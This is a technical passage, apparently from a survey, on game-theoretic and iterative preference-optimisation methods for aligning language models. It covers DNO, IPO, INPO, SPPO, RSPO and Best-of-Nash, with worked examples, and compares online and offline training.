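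Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the method of Rosset and colleagues, fits this equation with a classification loss. Let β = 1/η. (Their paper calls this quantity η.) Every candidate policy π has an internal reward relative to π_t:

r_π(y) = β log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) + β log Z_t

The exact update is the policy whose internal reward equals the win rate P(y ≻ π_t) for every response. For a pair of responses, the internal rewards and the win rates differ by

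Δ_π = β log( π(y1)/π_t(y1) ) − β log( π(y2)/π_t(y2) )

Δ* = P(y1 ≻ π_t) − P(y2 ≻ π_t)

The logistic function turns the first difference into a prediction σ(Δ_π) and the second into a target σ(Δ*), both between 0 and 1. The DNO loss is the cross-entropy between them:

L = −σ(Δ*) log σ(Δ_π) − σ(−Δ*) log σ(−Δ_π)

The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ_π is σ(Δ_π) − σ(Δ*). It is negative when Δ_π is below Δ*, zero when the two are equal, and positive when Δ_π is above Δ*. The loss is therefore lowest at the exact update.

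In the even cycle from the last section, with π_t = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and η = 3, the win rates of y2 and y3 against π_t are 0.550 and 0.467. Their difference, Δ*, is 0.083, so the target is σ(0.083) = 0.521. The exact update moves y2 from 0.300 to 0.347 and y3 from 0.200 to 0.180, so their log-ratios differ by 0.25. Multiplying this by β = 1/3 gives 0.083, which matches Δ*.

The loss looks like a reward model's but makes no Bradley–Terry assumption. The target σ(Δ*) is just an increasing function of the gap in win rates, not the probability that anyone prefers y1 to y2. Replacing σ with another increasing function would not move the minimum.

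The training pairs can come from any source, including a stronger model, because the equation holds for all pairs. Policy gradients don't allow this. But DNO's loss uses each response's average win rate against π_t, which takes many comparisons per response to estimate. REBEL, a 2024 method from Gao and colleagues, can fit the same differences with a squared loss, but it also requires these estimates.

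#### One verdict per pair

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), the fixed-opponent method that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, gets by with single verdicts. Its loss is

( log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) − 1/(2τ) )²

The 1/2 in 1/(2τ) is a difference in win rates. Suppose the data contain two responses equally often, and one always beats the other. The winner draws against itself and beats the loser, so its win rate against the data is 3/4, and the loser's is 1/4. The best reply to the data, with a penalty of τ, separates their log-ratios by (3/4 − 1/4)/τ = 1/(2τ). If the better response wins only 80% of the time, the target for this separation is 1/(2τ) in four comparisons out of five and −1/(2τ) in the fifth. The best fit is 0.3/τ, which is again the difference in win rates, 0.65 − 0.35, divided by τ.

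Unlike DPO's loss, IPO's has a finite minimum even for a pair with only one verdict.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes Calandriello and colleagues' (2024) online version of IPO. It draws both responses from the current policy and computes the gradient as if they came from a fixed source. Training can then converge only to the equilibrium of the regularised game. A variant, IPO-MD, samples from a geometric mixture of the policy and π_ref, as Nash-MD does.

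INPO, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, works in rounds. In each round it samples pairs from π_t, obtains one verdict per pair and minimises

( h(y_w, y_l) − η/2 )²

where h(y, y') = log( π(y)/π_t^mix(y) ) − log( π(y')/π_t^mix(y') )

Here π_t^mix is the geometric mixture of π_t and π_ref with weight ητ on π_ref. Its normalising constant cancels too, and INPO never has to sample from it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss differs only by a constant from the squared error against the true gap, η [ P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t) ]. Single verdicts are enough because each response's opponents are sampled from π_t, so over many pairs its verdicts average to its win rate against π_t. The proof assumes that both responses are independent samples from π_t, so it does not hold if one samples several responses and pairs the best with the worst.

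INPO approximates multiplicative weights when τ = 0. When τ = 1/η, π_t drops out of the mixture, leaving the IPO loss on samples from π_t. Each round then moves the policy all the way to the penalised best response to π_t, and the iterations can diverge if τ is too small.

With only one pair per prompt, all these losses share DPO's weakness of letting probability drift to responses outside the data. Suppose π_t gives the winner 0.3, the loser 0.3 and everything else 0.4, and the loss is lowest when the winner is twice as likely as the loser. The loss is the same whether the policy moves to 0.4 and 0.2, leaving 0.4 for everything else, or to 0.2 and 0.1, leaving 0.7 for responses that nobody has compared.

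### A constant in place of the normaliser

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit the update for each response separately, which avoids this ambiguity but leaves Z_t in the equation. They point out that one could estimate Z_t, since it is the average of exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ) over responses from π_t. That takes extra samples and extra calls to the oracle. SPPO sets log Z_t to η/2 instead, which gives the loss

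( log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − η [ P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ] )²

A response that wins half the time should keep its probability, one that wins more should gain, and one that wins less should lose.

In the experiments, Wu and colleagues sample five responses per prompt and use PairRM to compare every pair. The average of a response's five win probabilities, including 1/2 against itself, estimates P(y ≻ π_t). They train only on the responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores, to match earlier work on iterative DPO.

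#### How good is the constant?

The last section showed that log Z_t is never less than η/2. The gap depends on how much the win rates vary. Wu and colleagues calculate log Z_t for two extreme cases. If every preference is a coin flip and there are enough responses, all win rates are close to one half and log Z_t is about η/2. If a strict ranking decides every comparison, the win rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and log Z_t = log( (e^η − 1)/η ).

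| η | SPPO's constant, η/2 | log Z_t under a strict ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.70 |
| 1000 | 500 | 993 |

For small η the constant is a good approximation whatever the preferences are. In the even cycle with η = 3, log Z_t is 1.505, almost exactly the 1.5 that SPPO uses. But Wu and colleagues trained with η = 1000, where the constant can be wrong by nearly a factor of two. The coin-flip argument doesn't justify the constant at this η either, because the win rates within a sample of K responses are close enough to one half only if K is well above η²/8, which is 125,000, and they used five responses.

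The targets also cannot be reached at η = 1000. A response with a win rate of 0.75 has a target of 250, which means multiplying its probability by e^250. In a 500-token response, the average token would need to become 1.65 times as likely, which is impossible for any token that already has a probability above 0.61.

Even so, the wrong constant does little harm. Let δ be the amount by which log Z_t exceeds η/2. Expanding the square shows that SPPO's loss equals the loss with the correct constant plus 2δ KL(π_t‖π), apart from terms that don't depend on π. The error therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the last policy, and the gradient of this penalty is zero at the start of a round, when π equals π_t.

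At that point, the direction that reduces SPPO's loss is proportional to

[ P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ] ∇ log π(y)

This is again the policy gradient, with the same baseline as Nash-MD-PG but without the penalty. Wu and colleagues call SPPO a semi-online policy gradient because it collects samples once per round instead of at every step. They also note that the constant is, in hindsight, a baseline, which needn't be exact.

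In the SPPO experiments, which used η = 1000, the learning rate and the number of training steps limit how far the policy moves, because training stops long before the policy meets the targets. This is probably fortunate, since an exact multiplicative-weights update with η = 1000 would make y2 almost certain after one round on the even cycle, where its equilibrium probability is only one third.

This reading has a weakness, because the baseline is harmless only on average over random samples from π_t, and the best and worst of five samples are not random.

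SPPO's advantage over the pairwise losses is clearest with a single pair. Let A and B be the log-ratios of a winner and a loser, with win rates of 3/4 and 1/4 estimated from that pair alone. SPPO's loss is then

(A − η/4)² + (B + η/4)² = ½ (A − B − η/2)² + ½ (A + B)²

The first term on the right is half of INPO's loss with τ = 0. The second term is new, and it grows when both probabilities fall together. It is 1.13 in the example where 0.7 of the probability goes to responses nobody has compared, and 0.007 for the policy that keeps that share at 0.4.

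### DNO-Prct step by step

DNO's exact loss needs win rates that are expensive to estimate, so Rosset and colleagues ran a simpler procedure, DNO-Prct (for "practical"). Their main experiments used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, split into three parts, with one part for each round. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a gold response to every prompt in advance. Round t goes as follows:

1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t. A simple filter marks very repetitive ones as losers.
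2. Add the gold response, which makes six candidates.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo read the candidates side by side and rate each on a six-point scale, using a rubric with criteria such as correctness and conciseness.
4. Form pairs in which the winner scored 5 or 6 and the loser scored at least two points less. A one-point margin is enough if the winner came from the model in training.
5. Mix in old pairs, up to 30% from the previous round, 15% from the one before it, and so on. Rosset and colleagues do this to stop the model from returning to earlier bad habits.
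6. Train for at most one pass on the DPO loss, with π_t as the reference policy.

At the end they keep whichever checkpoint does best on validation data.

Suppose the five samples score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the gold response scores 5. The sample with a 6 beats all five others, the sample with a 5 beats three, and the gold response beats two. That gives ten training pairs out of a possible fifteen, and the model's own responses win eight of them.

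Because the last step uses the ordinary DPO loss, DNO-Prct is iterative DPO with a particular way of choosing pairs. Rosset and colleagues describe it this way, and so does *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), which re-implements the procedure and contrasts it with the usual form of online DPO. That form keeps a fixed reference policy and labels one new pair per prompt in each small batch.

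Resetting the reference after each round weakens the pull towards the original model, even when a reward model fits the preferences perfectly. If every round recovers the same reward r, the policy after three rounds is proportional to π_1(y) exp( 3r(y)/β ). Three rounds with β = 0.1 then have the same effect as one round with β ≈ 0.033.

### How close iterative DPO comes to a game update

Rosset and colleagues suggest that carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the equilibrium of any preference game. There is some truth in this, although it is surprising because the DPO loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent cyclic preferences.

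Take the cleanest case, where both responses in every pair are independent samples from π_t, each pair gets one random verdict, and the policy fits the data exactly. The implicit reward r(y) = β log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) is then a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to comparisons among π_t's own responses. Munos and colleagues proved that such a fit reproduces every response's average win rate:

Σ_y' π_t(y') σ( r(y) − r(y') ) = P(y ≻ π_t)

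The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate against π_t gets a higher implicit reward, even if the preferences contain cycles. When the fitted rewards are close together, σ(z) is about 1/2 + z/4, so r(y) is about 4 P(y ≻ π_t) plus a constant. One round of iterative DPO is then approximately a multiplicative-weights update with a step size of 4/β.

In the even cycle with β = 4/3, a round of iterative DPO gives almost the same policy as multiplicative weights with η = 3. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the corresponding step size η is 40, and one round raises the probability of y2 from 30% to about 88%. This helps explain why iterative DPO jumped from near certainty on one response to near certainty on another in the three-response game of Liu and colleagues.

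A single Bradley–Terry fit hides cycles in the preferences. Refitting the model against new opponents each round exposes these cycles as scores that change with the policy. Iterative DPO therefore approximates a game update, and it has the same tendency to cycle. The approximation is worst when one response is preferred almost every time, because Bradley–Terry rewards are unbounded while win rates stay between 0 and 1.

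DNO-Prct departs from this clean case, and from DNO's exact loss, in several ways.

The DPO loss gives the winner a weight of 1, which is too high. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Δ* is at most 1 and the winner's weight in DNO's loss is at most σ(1) = 0.73. Rosset and colleagues close most of the gap by multiplying both the win rates and β by the same number, which leaves the exact update unchanged. For two responses whose win rates differ by 0.5, a factor of ten raises the weight from 0.62 to 0.993. But a DPO coefficient of 0.1 then corresponds to an underlying β of 0.01, or a game step of 100. A larger coefficient also requires more data for the fit, which is why Rosset and colleagues keep only pairs with large margins. According to Tsai and colleagues, the margin is an approximation device, and convergence to equilibrium doesn't depend on it.

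The DPO loss also treats a narrow win and a crushing one alike once both pass the filter.

DNO-Prct's use of ratings is a more serious departure. A rating and the average win rate against π_t both give each response a single score, but the win rate depends on what π_t writes. When preferences are cyclic, the best response changes with the opponent. A rating against a fixed rubric stays the same whatever π_t writes, and if all the ratings work this way, DNO-Prct is maximising a fixed reward.

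A response's score could depend on its opponents only because the responses are read side by side. There is slight evidence that it does, since the gold responses' average rating fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds as the trained model improved, even though GPT-4 Turbo had written all of them beforehand. However, each round used different prompts, and Rosset and colleagues are unsure what caused the drop.

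The gold and old pairs also change the opponent. Even with true win rates, each sampled response would be compared with four of the model's other samples and one answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The method would then train the model to beat this mixture, and the resulting policy may not be an equilibrium. Old pairs could help in a cyclic game by keeping past opponents in the training data, as fictitious play does, but nobody chose the proportions for that purpose.

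Finally, the convergence proof for DNO applies to the average of all its policies, but DNO-Prct returns only one of them. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the guarantees don't apply to the practical procedure. That seems right, and the same is true of nearly every method here once a neural network and a few thousand gradient steps replace the exact update.

### Putting back the pull towards the reference policy

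SPPO and DNO-Prct limit how far the policy moves in each round, but they don't keep it close to π_ref over many rounds. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *RSPO* that this is risky when the oracle is a small learned model such as PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. Such a model may judge responses from π_ref well but make mistakes on the unfamiliar ones that the policy generates later.

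A small but consistent error in the oracle can push the policy almost entirely towards one kind of answer. Suppose people are indifferent between a short answer and a padded one, but the oracle gives the padded one a 55% chance of winning. Under multiplicative weights, every round adds 0.05η to the log-odds of padding. If η = 3 and the policy starts by padding half the time, it pads 95% of the time after 20 rounds and approaches 100% after that. In the regularised game with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that pads half the time, the equilibrium policy pads 62% of the time.

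RSPO (regularised self-play policy optimisation) adds the missing penalty to SPPO's loss:

( log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − η [ P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ] )² + λ R(π, π_ref)

R measures the distance from the reference policy, and λ sets its weight. Tang and colleagues show that the same template produces the gradient of Nash-MD when it uses the mixture opponent, the usual KL penalty, and samples from the current policy. SPPO is the case with no penalty.

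Nash-MD and INPO already regularize towards π_ref, but their geometric mixture works only with KL(π‖π_ref), which is large when the policy produces responses that the reference policy almost never would. RSPO can also use KL(π_ref‖π), which is large when the policy stops producing responses that the reference policy does produce, or a combination of the two.

The penalty discourages moving away from π_ref whether the change is a real improvement or results from an oracle's mistake. How strong it should be depends on how far the oracle can be trusted on responses unlike those from π_ref, which is hard to know without asking people to judge the new responses.

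### Solving the game without training

All of these approximations arise because the new policy has to be represented in a network's parameters. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) leaves the parameters unchanged. For each prompt, its Best-of-Nash method samples N responses from an existing model, compares every pair using a preference model, and calculates the equilibrium of the game restricted to those N responses. It then samples its answer from that equilibrium.

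The normalising constant is now a sum of N terms, so it can be computed directly. The method also works with models that are available only through an API. It resembles best-of-N sampling, which returns the response with the highest reward, but it can spread probability over several responses when none beats all the others.

Best-of-Nash finds the equilibrium by linear programming, in time that grows as N^3.5. Nash Mirror Descent, from the same paper, needs less computation. It runs optimistic mirror descent on the N probabilities and returns the average of its policies. Averaging is practical here because each policy is a list of N numbers, but it is impractical for large networks.

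The method has to run new comparisons for every prompt, 120 for 16 candidates and 2,016 for 64. It also can't return a response that the base model didn't sample.

Hosseini and colleagues bound the duality gap of Best-of-Nash by 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error on pairs from the base model. C measures coverage and equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response. If the rarest of three responses has a probability of 0.2 and ε is 0.01, then C is 5 and the gap is at most 0.15 with 106 samples.

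For a real language model, C is so large that the bound exceeds 1, which the gap can never do. The bound is therefore useful only if very rare responses are excluded from the game. The paper proves that no method of this kind can do fundamentally better in the worst case. An equilibrium over a few samples therefore covers only responses the base model was already likely to write, and finding a better response outside that set still requires a better model or many more samples.

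## What fresh samples contribute

Almost every equilibrium method trains on fresh samples from the model, but so do RLHF and iterative DPO.

| Method | Who generates the responses | What scores them | Does the opponent move? | Does the reference policy reset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | The current policy, at every step | A reward model, usually fixed | No opponent | No |
| One-shot DPO | π_ref or other models, once | Recorded verdicts | No | No |
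| Iterative DPO | The current policy, every round | A reward model, a judge or people | Only if a pairwise oracle gives the verdicts | Often |
| Equilibrium methods | The current policy, sometimes with a teacher or past policies | A pairwise oracle | Yes | In DNO, SPPO and COMAL; Nash-MD and INPO keep the original |

In iterative DPO, the policy's own samples act as an opponent only if a pairwise oracle labels them, because a fixed reward model gives a response the same score no matter which response it is compared with.

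Resampling and the equilibrium objective are separate choices, and all four combinations exist. One-shot DPO uses neither. PPO combines fresh samples with a reward model. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) does the same, although it sets up a game, because the players are the policy and the reward model. In each round, the last policy becomes the reference and supplies one response in every new pair. The new policy then maximises its improvement over that reference under the least favourable reward model that still fits the preference labels. The method assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, so it cannot represent cyclic ones.

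Nash-MD and DNO combine fresh samples with an equilibrium objective. The remaining combination, an equilibrium objective with a fixed set of comparisons, has been studied mainly in theory. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* cites analyses by Ye and colleagues (2024) and Huang and colleagues (2025).

How much fresh responses reveal about preferences depends on what judges them. In some runs, the original oracle judges every new pair, which adds information about its preferences. In others, a model fitted to an old dataset judges the pairs, so they add no information about people's preferences beyond what that dataset contained. The theory of resampling mostly concerns the first case, while two of the most careful experiments concern the second.

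### How well the data cover the update

The main theoretical reason to resample is coverage, which is how often the training data include the responses that matter for the next update. Rosset and colleagues put a number on it in their analysis of DNO. Let π_{t+1} be the exact update and π̂ the policy that training actually produces. For two responses, the error in the trained policy's log-odds is

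d(y1, y2) = log( π_{t+1}(y1)/π̂(y1) ) − log( π_{t+1}(y2)/π̂(y2) )

The coverage coefficient, which they call a concentrability coefficient, compares the average squared error in two places:

C_t = E[ d(y1, y2)² ] with y1 from π_{t+1} and y2 from π̂, divided by E[ d(y1, y2)² ] with y1 from μ1 and y2 from μ2

Here μ1 and μ2 are the policies that generated the training pairs. The top line is the error on responses that the new policies write, and the bottom line is the error on the training data. A large C_t means that the trained policy can look accurate on its data and still be wrong where it counts. The theorem says that, with high probability,

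E[ TV(π̂, π_{t+1})² ] ≤ constant × C_t R² log(|Π|/δ) / N

TV is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities. N is the number of training pairs, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. R is a limit on the internal rewards, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

For example, suppose that the exact update gives some response c a probability of 0.4 and the trained policy gives it 0.2, while the two agree on the relative odds of all other responses. Then d is nonzero only when exactly one response in the pair is c, and its size is the same for all such pairs, so it cancels from the ratio. The numerator is proportional to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. If c makes up 1% of an old dataset, the denominator is proportional to 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02, and C_t is about 22. If the pairs instead come from the current policy, which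 writes c 10% of the time, C_t is about 2.4. The old dataset would need about nine times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

By this measure, the best source of pairs would be close to π_{t+1}. Sampling from π_t and rejecting some of the responses can approximate π_{t+1}, but Rosset and colleagues expect the extra sampling to roughly cancel the benefit of better coverage. Sampling from π_t without rejection is simpler, and the same samples can serve as opponents when estimating win rates. The coverage argument does not depend on the game, because replacing the win rate with a fixed reward would leave the coefficient unchanged. The argument for resampling therefore applies equally to RLHF and DPO.

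The DNO theorem covers one round at a time. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes over many rounds of DPO, in a narrower setting. Preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and each policy has the form π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θ·φ(y)). Here φ(y) is a fixed list of features and θ holds the weights to learn. The target is the RLHF optimum, with weights θ*.

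Let C(r) be the worst coverage of the target by any policy whose weights lie within distance r of θ*. If a round begins at distance r_k and collects n fresh comparisons, then apart from factors that stay the same between rounds, the next distance satisfies

r_{k+1}² ≤ C(r_k) / n

A policy closer to the target generates more informative pairs, and training on them brings the next policy even closer. Offline training keeps the coverage of its starting policy, C(R), where R is the largest possible starting distance.

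Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, offline training needs on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the target. With enough fresh samples per round, DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε). If C(R) = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and we ignore constants and hidden logarithmic factors, offline training needs a million comparisons and DPO with fresh samples needs about 39,000.

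Most of the 39,000 is needed to get started. The first batch still comes from the initial policy, so each batch has to contain about C(R) comparisons before the theorem applies. The paper also shows that if half of each batch comes from a fixed offline set of responses, chosen to be as informative as possible about θ, two rounds are enough and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C(R). Choosing that set requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt, which is hard to do for a language model. But the result means that the advantage comes from informative pairs, and recent samples are only one way to get them.

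Kim and colleagues also argue against resetting the reference policy, because the reward's effect accumulates until only the highest-scoring response remains. They recommend either keeping the original π_ref or subtracting the reward already reflected in the policy. Their goal is the penalised RLHF optimum, so this advice does not apply to methods such as COMAL that seek the equilibrium of the original game.

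### The same loss on old and new samples

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind RSPO, ran an early controlled test of resampling on four public datasets. The datasets cover summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers.

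A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, trained separately on each dataset, relabelled the data as a substitute for human judgment. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm first fitted a proxy preference model of the same size to those pairs, then trained the policy on its own samples, using the proxy to choose the preferred ones. Both arms used the IPO loss. The golden model evaluated each policy by comparing it with a fixed, strong baseline on 2,048 prompts.

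The study compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the supervised model. In both arms, performance rose and then fell as the divergence grew, because each optimised an imperfect substitute for the golden preferences. The online arm generally did better at a given divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest on summarisation and helpfulness.

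The offline arm was tuned over learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online arm used one setting throughout, so poor offline tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. However, a KL budget doesn't measure computation, and the online arm used more of it. The evaluation prompts also came from the training set.

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

1. The online data might cover more responses. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. This barely improved on ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online arm. They concluded that coverage alone could not explain the gap.
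2. The offline responses might be too poor. Training offline on pairs written by the final online policy, which was much better, produced only a slight improvement over the supervised model. This counts against the explanation.
3. The offline policy might be worse at telling good responses from bad. This was half right. The proxy models classified 70–90% of training pairs correctly, while offline policies used as classifiers peaked at about 70%. But more accurate offline policies did not write better responses, and the online policies wrote the best responses while classifying the original pairs no better than chance.
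4. The problem might be a loss that contrasts winners with losers. The researchers replaced IPO with simple imitation of the winner and still found a gap on two of three datasets. With this loss, though, the shuffled data did about as well as online training, so coverage explained more of the difference.
5. Larger policies might close the gap. It narrowed slowly up to 11 billion parameters but did not disappear.

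The coverage results are less of a problem for the theory than they seem. Tang and colleagues tested whether a wider range of responses helps, whereas the coverage coefficient measures whether the data include what the policy is about to generate. In a further experiment, offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from close to the starting policy. Widening the quality gap between the two responses did not help on its own. The theory would predict this for the first steps of training. It explains the shuffled-data results less well, because those data include responses from late in the online run.

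Shuffling the samples over short distances did no harm, but performance fell as the shuffling increased. This suggests that samples can be somewhat out of date without hurting performance.

Offline training also lowered the probability of the winning responses in its dataset, much more than online training did. It seems to have separated winners from losers by lowering the probability of both, but lowering the losers' more. The probability they lost had to go to other responses, as in the earlier toy cases.

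A more serious difficulty is that the two arms use the same loss formula but optimise different objectives. On a fixed dataset, IPO trains the policy against a fixed opponent, whereas on the policy's own samples it optimises towards the equilibrium of the regularised game. The online arm therefore changed both the samples and the objective, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the gap.

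Rosset and colleagues ran a similar shuffling test, called DNO-Lookahead. They mixed all the preference pairs from three rounds of DNO-Prct and trained the initial model on them for one pass. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate was about 18.2%, compared with 24.97% for the original three rounds. After correcting for length, the drop was smaller, from 22.59% to 18.58%. Ordinary offline DPO, with four passes over UltraFeedback's original responses, scored 18.22% before the correction and 19.49% after it. Pairs from later, better policies therefore gave no advantage over offline DPO once they were shuffled.

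On MT-Bench, in which a judge scores answers to 80 two-turn questions out of 10, the shuffled run scored higher, at 7.70 against 7.48. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has about ten times as many prompts. Another possible reason for the drop on AlpacaEval is that a single offline run lacks DNO-Prct's resets of the reference policy, so with a similar β it would probably have moved less from its starting policy, whatever order the pairs came in.

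### Fresh samples without an equilibrium

Scoring responses with a fixed reward gives a cleaner test because it removes the moving opponent. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* does this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two tasks. A program checks the final answers to mathematics problems, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scores responses to general instructions taken from real ChatGPT conversations.

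The offline run used DPO on responses from the starting model. The other DPO runs refreshed the sampling model every s training steps, with s as low as 1. The researchers also trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no critic.

| Training | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC win rate | Arena-Hard score |
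|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

MATH500 is a set of math problems, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user prompts. The chat runs used s = 10 and s = 5 because s = 100 was unstable there.

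Fresh samples gave large gains even though none of these runs aimed at a preference equilibrium. On every measure, offline DPO still improved on the starting model about half as much as online DPO did. In mathematics, refreshing the samples every 100 steps did as well as refreshing them at every step, to within the standard errors of just over one point. In chat, refreshing every 10 steps was almost as good as refreshing at every step on AlpacaEval but about seven points worse on Arena-Hard. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than the choice between old and new samples, and neither algorithm was better on both chat benchmarks.

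The chat results may exaggerate the gap. Those runs trained for 1,500 steps on only 1,000 prompts, or about 47 passes through the data. The online runs saw new responses on every pass, while the offline run reused the same pairs. The researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run, which should limit the damage from overfitting. The mathematics runs drew on about 260,000 problems, so repetition is less likely to explain the five-point difference there. The reference policy may also have affected the results, since the researchers kept it fixed in some configurations and updated it together with the sampling model in others.

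In that study the same scorer labelled both old and new responses, so each new response gave the learner more information about how the scorer rates responses. This doesn't explain why resampling helps when the scorer was fitted to the offline data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines this case and proves that if the policy and the reward model can express the same reward functions, and optimisation is exact, RLHF and DPO have the same optima however much data there is. Sampling from the policy can't create new human judgements, so in principle it should add nothing.

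Fresh samples improved results in experiments that trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline and online versions used the same DPO loss, human comparisons and number of training steps. The offline version trained directly on the comparisons. The online version fitted a reward model to them, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and trained on the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap was about the same when both versions had only a fraction of the data.

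Choosing the best and worst of 25 responses also makes the contrast within each pair larger than in most human comparisons, so some of this lead may come from how the researchers chose the pairs. In another experiment, they built an offline dataset from summaries written by the supervised model, which was the starting point for training, and had GPT-4o pick the winners. Offline DPO on this dataset did about as well as a round of online DPO that sampled from the same supervised model. But a further round that sampled from the trained DPO policy still improved it, without any new judgments from GPT-4o.

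Swamy and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the advantage does not seem to come from having more samples. Both arms used the same penalty for departing from the reference policy, so regularisation alone can't explain it either.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If a simple reward model can describe what people want, a limited dataset may be enough to learn it. Training the policy against that reward model then limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline DPO learns the policy directly, so it has to search a much larger set. As evidence, reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models as large as the policy.

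If the explanation is right, resampling should stop helping when judging a summary is as hard as writing one, and the researchers found two such cases. With two-word summaries, online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. With ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary follows the wording of a human reference, online DPO gave no improvement over offline DPO. An extra pass of offline DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

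These cases fit the explanation but don't rule out others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and the coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. Under ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict a summary's overlap with a reference it isn't given, so its labels for new summaries may be poor.

Coverage explains why new verdicts on the current policy's responses are more useful than extra verdicts on older responses. The difference in difficulty between judging and writing explains how a learned judge can help without any new verdicts. Most practical runs probably benefit from both effects, and neither requires an equilibrium objective.

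### What resampling costs

Resampling requires the model to generate text throughout training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, each single-task run used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generation. Refreshing the sampling model less often makes generation more efficient, because all the responses needed before the next refresh can be generated in parallel while training continues. Each DPO training step also needs only two responses per prompt and uses less memory than a GRPO step.

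The number of samples depends heavily on the method. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* reports an experiment with 20,000 prompts per round, in which INPO used eight responses per prompt, or 160,000 per round. XPO, a DPO variant with an exploration bonus, needed twice as many because it also samples from the reference policy. Each response then needs a score. A small reward model can score millions of responses cheaply, but people can't, and using a large language model as a judge may cost more than the training.

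Mistakes can also build up, because a labelling error in one round of DNO-Prct affects every later round. Rosset and colleagues write that the only remedy is to go back to the round where the error began, though the process is already very slow and expensive.

Online runs can become unstable as well. In the mathematics runs of the Llama study, the model's next-token choices became much less varied under every method except offline DPO, although the researchers could not measure the offline model in the same way. Responses sometimes collapsed to very short ones, especially when the reference policy stayed fixed. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' advice to keep it fixed. Their argument concerns where training ends up after many rounds, but practitioners also have to keep the run stable until then.

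Finally, fresh samples do not solve the exploration problem shown by INPO's lower bound. DENPO, the practical version of ENPO, is meant to address this problem with a lighter form of ENPO's exploring policy. In a test on Llama 3 8B Instruct with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, DENPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 44.3% at the default step size, slightly below INPO's 45.8%. With a step eight times as large, DENPO reached 47.9% while INPO fell to 26.8%, below the starting model. But DENPO also adds a term that stabilises training, and this is the more obvious reason for an advantage that appears only with large steps.

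### What developers use

Published accounts of how developers train their models mostly describe combining fresh samples with a reward. In early 2025, Swamy and colleagues reported that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used online reinforcement learning, citing the reports on GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. The Llama 3 report, however, describes several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with new preference data between rounds, which is closer to iterative DPO than to PPO.

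For reasoning models, the reward often comes from checking an answer. The Llama study cites DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3. DeepSeek-R1's developers applied GRPO at scale in 2025 to tasks with checkable answers, and also trained the model on tasks without them. Tülu 3 is an open model from late 2024 whose developers used online reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

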